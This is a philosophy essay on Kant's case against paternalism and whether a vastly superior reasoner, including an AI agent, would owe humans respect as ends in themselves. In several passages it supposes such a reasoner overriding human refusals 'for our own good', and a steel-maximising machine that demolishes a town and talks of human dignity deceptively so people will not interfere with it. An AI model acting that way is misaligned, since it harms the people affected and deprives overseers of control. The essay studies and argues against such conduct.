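Kant argues in *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right* (1793; 8:290–291) that a state may not govern adults paternally. Nobody may force others to be happy in the way he thinks best, and each person may pursue happiness as he sees fit if he leaves everyone else the same freedom. Under a paternal government, people would have to rely on the ruler's judgement about what makes them happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because the subjects would have no rights left.

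Kant considers even a kind and sensible ruler a despot if he governs as a father of the nation. According to *Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of Kant's terms, such a ruler treats the country as his property and the citizens as children, while a good ruler treats them as people who can determine their happiness for themselves. Kant takes a similar view of private kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that he permits most charity but not help that takes over the recipient's choice, such as improving her property without permission.

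Kant holds that we should be free from paternal rule because we are capable of having rights. This seems to be what we would want to tell a kindly superior reasoner, but it could answer that we are children compared with it. Kant also holds that children have rights against their parents, so having rights cannot be enough to make paternal treatment wrong. The relevant difference must be that adults can use their own understanding.

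In *An Answer to the Question: 'What is Enlightenment?'* (1784), Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without someone else's guidance. He thinks many adults have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it, so their immaturity is their own fault and others can easily set themselves up as their guardians. A timid adult needs encouragement to think for himself rather than a guardian. But Kant does not say in the essay how much understanding is enough.

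Kant also allowed an exception that undermines his objection. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he says that a husband can be his wife's legal master without violating their natural equality, if his authority rests only on his naturally superior ability to promote the interests of the household. Even if we reject Kant's opinion of women's abilities, we still have to address the general claim that superior ability gives someone a right to command. A superior reasoner living among us could make the same claim.

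### Wikler's problem

In a 1979 article, "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded", the philosopher Daniel Wikler questioned whether a person's lesser intelligence justifies overriding their choices. (The title's term for people with intellectual disabilities was standard then but is now dated and often offensive.) Suppose Frank, who has a mild intellectual disability, wants to buy a caravan on credit. He does not understand that the interest will cost him more than the caravan, so his guardian stops him. Many of us would approve. But a financial genius may understand our mortgages much better than we do. If Frank's lesser intelligence justifies overriding his choice, it seems that the genius may override ours. To accept the guardian's intervention but not the genius's, we need to explain how the two cases differ.

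The answer depends on what competence is. On a relative view, someone is incompetent if she is much less able than the people around her. This view gives the genius what he wants, but it has strange results. If Frank moved to a town where everyone had the same disability, he would become competent to buy the caravan, although he would understand the contract no better and lose just as much money. Likewise, an ordinary adult could lose the right to manage her own savings because geniuses moved into her neighborhood.

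On a threshold view, someone is competent if she is good enough at the task. A woman who can reach everything in her kitchen would gain nothing there by being a foot taller. If most adults understand a simple loan well enough to decide whether they want it, the genius's extra insight does not entitle him to decide for them. Frank's guardian may step in only because Frank falls short of what the decision requires.

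The threshold view is clearly better. It also makes sense of Estlund's suggestion that a "competence gap" can justify paternalism in special cases, such as childhood, even though people generally have a right to make their own mistakes. Parents may overrule a four-year-old because the child cannot yet look after herself, not because they are so much cleverer. If the size of the gap justified paternalism, a superior reasoner could treat us as we treat children.

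This threshold also differs from a threshold for moral status. Frank's trouble with credit does not make him less of an end in himself. Nor does it show that he needs a guardian for everything, since he may need help with loans but none with choosing his friends. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without removing protection they need.

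Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock refine the threshold view by holding that a choice requires more competence when it carries more risk, so a patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. This can be sensible in a hospital, where refusing a simple operation for appendicitis may be fatal. But if a superior reasoner saw a serious risk whenever we rejected its advice, we would count as competent to agree with it but not to disagree. Our consent would then be worth very little, since on Korsgaard's account consent requires a real chance to refuse.

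### When abler people set the tasks

Whether people are competent can depend on their surroundings. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson 2009) quotes a later essay by Wikler about people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities who manage well on certain farms but not in the city. Their abilities are the same in both places, but the majority has arranged city life to suit itself, which makes the others incompetent there. They then need supervision, and the majority takes away some of their rights to protect them.

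Wikler says that humane societies leave less able people as much choice as is compatible with protecting them and others. But he thinks we do not recognise a right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement that disadvantages the less able. He then imagines that technology has greatly enhanced the intelligence of some people but not others, and asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away the rights of the rest, presumably with good intentions. "In a word: yes," he writes. He also wonders whether we have good reason to distrust self-appointed guardians, or whether we object only because we would now be the ones under guardianship.

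*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a related loss, that of a say in political decisions. We exclude children and some cognitively disabled adults from politics by adopting institutions that are closed to them or too complicated for them. Superenhanced beings might claim the same right to introduce political arrangements that we could not understand. People without such a say could also lose control of their own lives, because they cannot easily stop others from making ordinary life harder.

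Wikler shows that the threshold view alone does not protect us. A defender of equality could reply that we have a claim against people who make our environment too difficult. If the owners of a town hall replace its ramp with stairs, they should put the ramp back rather than ban wheelchair users for their own safety. Similarly, enhanced people who introduced contracts that nobody else could read might owe the rest of us simpler ones, or free advice.

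This is a good reply, but we need to accept it in Frank's case too. We keep complicated forms of credit because they are useful to us, though some people cannot use them safely. If we think we may keep them and appoint guardians for those people, it is hard to object when the enhanced do the same to us. If we owe Frank contracts in plain language and a chance to cancel within a month, the enhanced would owe us something similar. In either case, there is a limit to how much convenience the more able have to give up.

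*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) offers a different defence, claiming that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent ones for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict those of ordinary ones. This is convincing if competence means a fixed minimum ability to run one's life. But if it means the ability to cope with whatever tasks one's society sets, ordinary people could become incompetent without changing, and the liberal would have no reason to treat them differently from Frank.

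A fixed minimum is plausible for many personal decisions. Choosing whom to marry or whether to have children does not become much harder when someone invents a new kind of loan. Even when a technical question is beyond us, we may understand enough to give or refuse consent. A patient can decide whether to have chemotherapy without following the biochemistry if she knows roughly how likely it is to work and what it will do to her. A superior reasoner that could tell us this much about our options would have a weaker excuse for deciding for us.

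### Whether ordinary adults choose well enough

So far, the argument has assumed that ordinary adults are good enough at running their own lives. Cholbi (2020), in *Equal Respect for Rational Agency*, lists evidence that we often choose badly. We give too much weight to the near future, and we mind a loss more than we value an equal gain. We follow vivid examples when we should look at all the evidence, and we stick with the default option. We are more likely to reject a plan described as having a 20 per cent chance of failure than the same plan described as having an 80 per cent chance of success.

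Conly argues for paternalism in *Against Autonomy*. She claims that our irrational choices often defeat our own goals, and that governments could help us reach those goals by preventing some of these choices. For example, a ban on cigarettes might help smokers who have been trying to quit for years.

This seriously challenges the threshold view because it suggests that nearly everyone falls below the threshold for some tasks. But it does not support rule by the clever. A ban on cigarettes, for example, would also bind the legislators who passed it, and clever people are among those who smoke. A superior reasoner without our biases would be in a different position, since it could make rules for us that it had no need to follow itself.

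### Authority over one's own life

Kantians can reply that they never based respect on choosing well. If a man lets his garden fill with weeds, a neighbour who gardens better still may not take it over, because the garden is his to manage. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a similar authority over one's own life, which he called personal sovereignty. He used it to argue against hard paternalism, which overrides even informed and voluntary choices. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson replies that Feinberg gives the best arguments against hard paternalism and that they all fail.

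The garden comparison shows what this authority would be like, but not why we have it. Cholbi offers an explanation. He first rejects the idea that we should respect only rational choices. That standard would give people very unequal respect, since we are unlikely to be equally bad at choosing. It would also treat a bad choice as a mere malfunction, like a knife's failure to cut, even though someone who chooses badly, unlike a knife, is still trying to follow reason.

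Cholbi thinks that a minimal capacity to respond to reasons is necessary for respect but not sufficient. He imagines a machine that pursues its programmed goals perfectly but does not care whether its choices are rational. We might admire the machine, but he thinks we would not owe it the respect we owe persons. In his view, we respect persons for their aspiration to govern their lives by reason, and we have this aspiration because governing our lives this way is difficult for us. This last claim seems doubtful, because a perfect reasoner might still care about reasoning well, just as a pianist who never plays a wrong note can still care about playing well. Caring about reasoning well therefore seems to matter more than finding it difficult.

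Some people, such as an easy-going man who never plans and rarely reflects, appear to have no such aspiration. Cholbi answers that this man usually thinks he has reasons for living as he does, for instance that planning would spoil his enjoyment. He is deciding what place reasoning should have in his life, not giving it up.

We aspire to govern our *own* lives rationally, so a paternalist who accepts all this still couldn't fulfil that aspiration by having a better reasoner decide for us. That would be like helping a mountaineer by flying her to the summit in a helicopter. Cholbi therefore distinguishes nudges, which exploit our biases for our own good, from boosts, which help us reason better. A canteen that puts salad at eye level because people tend to take what they see first is using a nudge. An app that tells them how many calories they have eaten that day gives them a boost.

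Cholbi's account explains what is wrong with paternalism better than a count of good and bad choices does. It also helps with Wikler's problem, because it requires only a modest level of capacity, and that level does not rise as society becomes more complicated. If we can no longer manage some task, a superior reasoner should prefer helping us with it to taking it over.

But the account still needs a threshold. Cholbi mentions a precocious child who aspires to make important decisions about her life but cannot yet respond to reasons properly. Her parents may still overrule her. This kind of respect does not apply to human beings who never have the ability or the aspiration, though he suggests that we may owe them another kind.

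### Modelling humans as autonomous

The same dispute has arisen about artificial agents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that a highly capable agent with fixed goals might pursue them in ways that violate our values and escape our control. He proposes agents that are uncertain about our objectives and try to learn them from what we say and do. This uncertainty gives an agent a reason to ask us before it acts. Russell favours treating our objectives as preferences about how our whole future lives should go.

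Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, argues that such agents should instead model us as autonomous in Kant's sense, able to set ends and act for moral reasons. In one of Wright's examples, a patient refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be best for her overall. An agent that considers only preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment and force or trick her into having it. If she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, it would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian agent would recognise that she wants to be well and is giving in to fear, but would not pretend she had chosen the treatment. It would respect her refusal first and then help her with the fear.

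If a patient's refusal is only evidence about her preferences, stronger evidence can outweigh it, but if she has the authority to refuse, her refusal settles what others may do. Wright worries that powerful agents that treat refusals only as evidence would gradually undermine human dignity, even if they made us "happy animals".

Still, a better model of people does not guarantee better treatment. A con man may understand that his victim can weigh reasons, which may help him deceive her. Conversely, designers could give a strict rule against overriding refusals to an agent that models only preferences. Wright's proposal therefore needs such a rule as well as a model, and the rule would have to distinguish the frightened adult from a child who refuses the same treatment.

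Russell's reliance on uncertainty is also a weak substitute for consent. On his proposal, an agent has less reason to ask us as it becomes surer of what we want, so one that knew us very well might hardly ask at all. But finding out what someone prefers is not our only reason for asking for consent. A surgeon who is certain that her patient will agree to an operation still has to ask him.

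## Whether a vastly superior reasoner would count humans as ends in themselves

Whether a superior reasoner must ask for our consent, as a surgeon must ask for her patient's, depends on whether it must regard humans as ends in themselves. Whether it *ought* to treat us as ends in ourselves is a separate question from whether it *would*, just as a burglar ought not to steal but may do so anyway. Kant's arguments mostly concern what a being ought to do, though he thinks the two questions have the same answer for one kind of being.

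### Kant's claim about higher beings

Kant compares humans with higher beings in "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786; translated into Portuguese by Joel Thiago Klein as *Início conjectural da história humana*). The essay retells the early chapters of Genesis as a four-step story about how people began to use reason. The first human tries a fruit that instinct did not recommend. With the fig leaf, he and his partner gain some control over sexual desire. They then learn to plan for the future, and to worry about it. Finally, he understands "that he was the genuine end of nature" (English wording from *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason*). At this point he tells the sheep that its fleece is for him, and dimly realises that he may not say anything similar to another human being.

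Kant says at 8:114 that this last step made humans the equals of all rational beings, whatever their rank. Humans have an equal claim to be ends in themselves, and everyone else must recognise it. Higher beings might have incomparably greater natural gifts, but these would not give them a right to do as they like with us. He adds that our equality with them rests on this claim, not on reason considered merely as a tool for satisfying desires.

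The contrast matters because a higher being would surpass us most in using reason as a tool. *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason* connects the first step, choosing the fruit, with the ability to find means to our ends and to pursue our own happiness. A higher being could outdo us at this as easily as a pocket calculator outdoes us at long division. If our status as ends in ourselves depended on such skill, we would have only a weak claim to it.

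What our status does depend on is less clear. Read literally, Kant bases our equality on our *claim* to be ends in ourselves, but claiming a status isn't enough to confer it. However, he refers here to Genesis 3:22, where God says that the man has become "like one of us" in knowing good and evil. The basis is therefore probably moral knowledge, which lets us make such claims and recognise them in others. This fits the *Groundwork*, published a year earlier, in which Kant assigns dignity to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality. It also explains why a higher being could not say to us what the man said to the sheep, since the sheep neither makes nor recognises such claims.

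Still, Kant does not prove any of this in the essay, which he introduces as recreation for the mind, not serious business. A higher being that wanted an argument would have to look to his moral theory.

### Rational beings on other planets

Kant took the possibility of other rational beings seriously. Herrero Olivera (2021), in *Kant y los otros seres racionales*, traces his interest in them from 1755 to 1798. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), Kant supposed that planets farther from the sun have more perfect inhabitants, some of whom would admire Isaac Newton as we admire a clever ape. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he said he would bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he mentioned rational beings who can think only out loud and wondered how they would get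 on with one another.

The *Groundwork* does not mention other planets, but Herrero Olivera points out how often it refers to rational beings other than humans. Kant says there that the moral law must hold for all rational beings, and that the command not to lie is not just for humans. If morality depended on human nature, a superior reasoner could treat it as a local custom. Because Kant bases morality on reason alone, he can hold that it binds even a being to whom Newton looks like an ape. This also means that we cannot appeal to anything peculiar to humans, such as how much we love our children, to explain why such a being should respect us.

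It is also hard to know what *is* peculiar to humans. *Kant's Aliens* (Clark, 2001) discusses Kant's admission in the *Anthropology* that we cannot say what characterises us among rational beings, because we have never met another rational species to compare ourselves with. If we met the beings who think out loud, we might discover that some of our ideas, such as those about privacy, have less to do with reason than we supposed. We should therefore be cautious about claiming to know what every rational being would value.

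### God and the holy will

The highest rational being Kant considers is God, who has what Kant calls a holy will, one that can want only what the moral law requires. Kant says in the *Groundwork* that imperatives do not apply to such a will, because it needs no command to do what it already wants. Strictly speaking, then, there is nothing God *ought* to do. But the moral law still describes what he does, and Kant writes in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that nobody, not even God, may use a human being merely as a means.

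If a superior reasoner had a holy will, we could therefore predict that it would treat us as ends in ourselves. But great intelligence does not make a will holy, since a being could reason brilliantly and still want things that morality forbids. Herrero Olivera stresses that Kant's other rational beings need not be angels. In the 1786 essay, Kant says that vice began with reason, because a creature that follows only instinct has no commands to break. A superior reasoner that wanted our land ought to respect us, just as a man who wants his neighbour's land ought to respect his neighbour, but it might not do so.

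### The argument from a shared capacity

Suppose that a superior reasoner values rational nature as such, and not only its own. The case for its having to respect us is then as follows:

1. The superior reasoner values rational nature wherever it occurs.
2. Valuing rational nature properly means treating each being that has it as an end in itself.
3. Humans have rational nature.
4. Above the minimum, having more of it does not give a being a stronger claim to such treatment.
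5. So the superior reasoner ought to treat humans as ends in themselves, just as it ought to treat its own kind.

The second premise is necessary because a superior reasoner could value rational nature the way a collector values paintings. A collector who loves paintings may sell a minor one to help pay for a masterpiece, and the reasoner might likewise replace all of us with better reasoners. Kant's view that anything with dignity has no equivalent rules this out.

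Nobody can treat a woman's reason as an end while treating the rest of her as raw material. A researcher who takes her kidney against her will is not treating her reason as an end, even if he admires her mind. A superior reasoner therefore could not respect our reason without respecting us, even though reason in a human being always comes mixed with hunger, moods and habits.

The conclusion is about what the superior reasoner ought to do. Even if the reasoner accepted every premise, it might not act on the conclusion, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

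The argument might not even show that a superior reasoner ought to respect humans. The reasoner might value only a richer capacity that humans lack, or hold that moral status rises with capacity. It might think human reflection is too slight to count as rational nature. It might also not be the kind of being that can have duties.

### A richer capacity than ours

A superior reasoner might say that it values the ability to survey all of one's motives at once, not just to question some of them occasionally. No human can do this, even when choosing a career. Human philosophers have also picked demanding capacities. Chaly discusses a conception of humanity that centres on rationally planning one's own life, and notes that it has trouble accounting for people in traditional societies and people who prefer spontaneity. If we can choose a capacity that excludes many ordinary adults, a superior reasoner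 can choose one that no human has.

A Kantian can ask why the richer capacity should matter so much, since killing someone is not usually worse because they have an admirable ability. The superior reasoner might answer, as Agar does about higher statuses in general, that humans should not expect to understand why.

A more promising argument starts from what the superior reasoner expects of us. Suppose it resents being lied to and tells people they had no right to do so. It is then treating them as able to recognise a duty and act on it, which nobody expects of a dog. On Kant's view, the ability that makes people subject to the moral law also gives them dignity. If he is right, anyone with enough of this ability to owe the superior reasoner honesty is also owed something by it. That would rule out the arrangement a feudal lord might accept, in which his serfs owe him honesty and he owes them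 none.

This reply works against a superior reasoner that holds us accountable and accepts Kant's link between duty and dignity, but not against one that makes no moral demands on us. Such a being might guard against our lies without resenting us for them, as we guard against wasps.

### Status that rises with capacity

A superior reasoner could agree that we share its rational capacity and still hold that moral status rises with the degree of that capacity. It might then say, as DeGrazia does on behalf of post-persons, that it has about as much justification for ranking itself above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals.

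One of Kant's examples, which Hamblin-Yule (2023) examines in *The Gallows Alien*, suggests why the degree of rationality might not matter. A man claims that he cannot resist his lust, but he would soon find that he could if someone were going to hang him immediately afterwards. Now suppose that his prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man. He may not be sure what he would do, but Kant thinks he knows that he *could* refuse. Hamblin-Yule emphasises that his eventual decision does not matter here. He recognises a duty that binds him even if he would die for obeying it, and this shows him that he is free.

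A superior reasoner asked to help destroy an innocent man would foresee more of the consequences than a human would, and might be far more likely to refuse. But its duty to refuse would be no more binding than a human's, just as a driver with perfect eyesight and a driver who needs glasses both have to stop at a red light. If being an end in itself depends on being subject to the moral law, greater intelligence does not make a being more of an end in itself.

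Someone who believes in degrees of status could object that people bound by the same rules may still differ in rank. A general and a private must both obey military law, but an army may take greater risks to rescue the general. Kant would answer that the private did not make military law, whereas every rational being makes the moral law for itself, with the same authority as every other.

This answer gives a superior reasoner a good reason not to use us merely as means. Like Christiano's reading of that rule, it helps less if the superior reasoner can rescue either a human or one of its own kind, but not both.

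Kant's argument may also fail to persuade a superior reasoner, which might sincerely base moral status on how reliably a being does its duty rather than on whether it has duties. If Kant is right, this reasoner would be mistaken and would wrong us whenever it used us merely as means, but his being right would not make us any safer.

### Whether human reflection is enough

Even a superior reasoner that accepted a threshold might conclude that we fall below it. We may explain a dog's guilty look as a reaction to its owner's tone of voice. The superior reasoner might similarly explain our talk about reasons as something we produce after our habits have settled what we will do. Kant himself did not think humans start out fully rational. In a passage Clark quotes, he describes man as an animal with the capability of reason, who can make himself into a rational animal.

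Hamblin-Yule considers how *we* could tell whether the members of another species were persons. She thinks each of us knows from our own case that we can act from duty, and is justified in assuming the same of other humans, but that we cannot extend this assumption to an alien by analogy. She proposes that we count a species as persons if at least one of its members has given up its physical life for the sake of its moral life.

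Ordinary sacrifices fail her test because they only trade one desire for another. Her dog distrusts the mailman but sometimes stops himself from barking to get a treat. A mouse that loves cheese will leave it alone if a cat is beside it. By contrast, the man who lets his prince hang him rather than lie gets nothing in return.

A superior reasoner would face the same problem in judging us, and it could use the same test. Humans would seem to pass, since people have died rather than betray someone or renounce their beliefs. But the reasoner could always suspect another motive, such as the hope of heaven or the fear of shame. Kant would have to concede this, because he thought we can never be certain of anyone's motives, including our own. Extending the result from these people to all humans also assumes that individuals share the status of their kind, which is disputed.

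Kant could reply that we know we are free through our awareness of the moral law, not by watching people. He calls this awareness a "fact of reason", meaning that we cannot infer it from anything else but cannot ignore it either. Hamblin-Yule compares it to seeing a cup of coffee on the table, since we neither choose to see the cup nor infer that it is there. This awareness may assure each of us that we are free, but it gives an outsider no evidence that we are.

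We could better show a superior reasoner that we can assess reasons by doing so in front of it. Suppose it plans to drain a lake, and a woman who lives on the shore objects. She explains why, answers its questions and concedes one point. She is then using the capacity it doubts she has. A parrot that has learned to say "Stop!" could not do this. Thinking slowly or acting mostly out of habit would not disqualify her.

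This is probably the most successful Kantian reply, because the superior reasoner only has to apply its own standard to what it sees. It could still judge wrongly, especially if it wanted the lake. The reply also does not protect newborns or adults with profound impairments, who cannot argue for themselves.

### Intelligence without agency

So far we have assumed that the superior reasoner can have duties. In the first preface to the *Religion*, Kant says that morality rests on the idea of a free agent who binds himself to unconditional laws through his own reason. On this view, a superior reasoner would have duties only if it could bind itself in this way.

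A machine might pursue a single goal, such as producing as much steel as possible. It could predict what people will do and invent new technology without ever evaluating whether the steel is worth having. Such a machine does not value rational nature, so the first premise is false of it. If it demolished a town to reach the iron ore underneath, this would be terrible for the people who lived there. But the machine would not wrong them any more than a flood would, although whoever started the machine might have wronged them.

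To plan well, a steelmaking machine has to check whether its forecasts are accurate and whether its furnaces waste fuel, but it can do this without asking whether to produce steel at all. A Kantian might hope that such a machine is impossible because any being that reasons well enough will eventually question its goals. Kant himself could not rely on this, since he allowed that a being might have reason that cannot, on its own, determine what it chooses.

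The Kantian therefore has no successful reply. There is nothing the machine ought to do, and what it would do depends on its goal and any limits people manage to place on it.

It might also be hard to tell whether we were dealing with such a machine, since it could talk convincingly about human dignity to make people less likely to interfere with it. Hamblin-Yule designed her test for living organisms, and it would be hard to apply to a machine with a backup copy, which would risk little by letting someone switch it off. The test would also miss a holy will, which never has to give up a desire for the sake of duty because none of its desires conflicts with duty. The best possible being and the steel-making machine might therefore both fail the test.

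### If only our good counted

Suppose instead that the superior reasoner is a moral agent but concludes, rightly or wrongly, that humans lack rational nature. Humans might still be ends in themselves in Korsgaard's passive sense, which means others must treat what is good for them as good absolutely. This sense could still cover humans because hunger, pain and loneliness are bad for us however poorly we reason.

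The protection could be quite strong. If the superior reasoner accepted Korsgaard's conclusions about animals, it would not eat us or experiment on us. But it would not have to respect our choices, so it could still manage us for our own good.

A superior reasoner that respected only our choices would have the opposite fault. It might never lie to us or coerce us, yet care little whether we were ill or hungry. This would not satisfy Kant, who thinks we should also further other people's ends, though he leaves us much freedom to decide how and how much to help.

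Whether Korsgaard's argument would apply to the superior reasoner depends partly on whether anything can be good or bad for it. Her argument starts from the importance that a being claims for its own good, and a reasoner for which nothing was good or bad would make no such claim. It could know that burns hurt us, as a colour-blind chemist can know which dye is red, yet see no reason to prevent them. The argument has more force if the reasoner can suffer. Even then, it might think that its good should come before ours when they conflict, because its life is richer.

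If we argued that our suffering matters even though we reason much less well than the superior reasoner, it could also ask why we treat hens as if their suffering did not matter. Our hypocrisy would not make the argument unsound, since a thief can be right that stealing is wrong. But anyone who denies that a hen's good matters in itself would need a different argument.

### What each account would give humans

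The table shows what a superior reasoner would owe humans on each account of moral standing, and what would prevent that account from protecting us. It assumes that the reasoner is a moral agent, since otherwise the reasoner would owe nobody anything. The table does not predict how the reasoner would behave.

| Account of standing | What it gives humans | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational nature, with a threshold | Ordinary adults are inviolable, and others must respect their choices | The threshold lies above us |
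| Rational nature, by degree | Some status, but far below the superior reasoner's | A gap so large that our status hardly counts |
| Fragments of reason | Respect for our limited reason, but perhaps not inviolability | A part of reason may have no share of the value of the whole |
| Potential for reason | Newborns count if ordinary adults do | The reason newborns will develop is too slight to count |
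| Membership of a rational kind | All humans have the same status | Humans are not a rational kind, or status does not depend on kind |
| Relationships of care | Standing for humans who have the right relationships | The superior reasoner is not part of those relationships and sees no reason to honour them |
| Reciprocity of benefit | A share in the gains from cooperation | We have nothing to offer and cannot do any harm |
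| Reciprocity of accountability | A claim to principles that we could not reasonably reject | It does not think it has to justify itself to us |
| Indirect duty | Limits on cruelty, for the superior reasoner's own sake or that of its equals | Cruelty to us does not affect its character or how it treats its equals |
| A good of one's own | Protection of our welfare, but not of our choices | What is good for us gives it no reason to act |
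| Equal status for all sentient beings | Equal weight for equal interests | The superior reasoner has more and stronger interests than we do |
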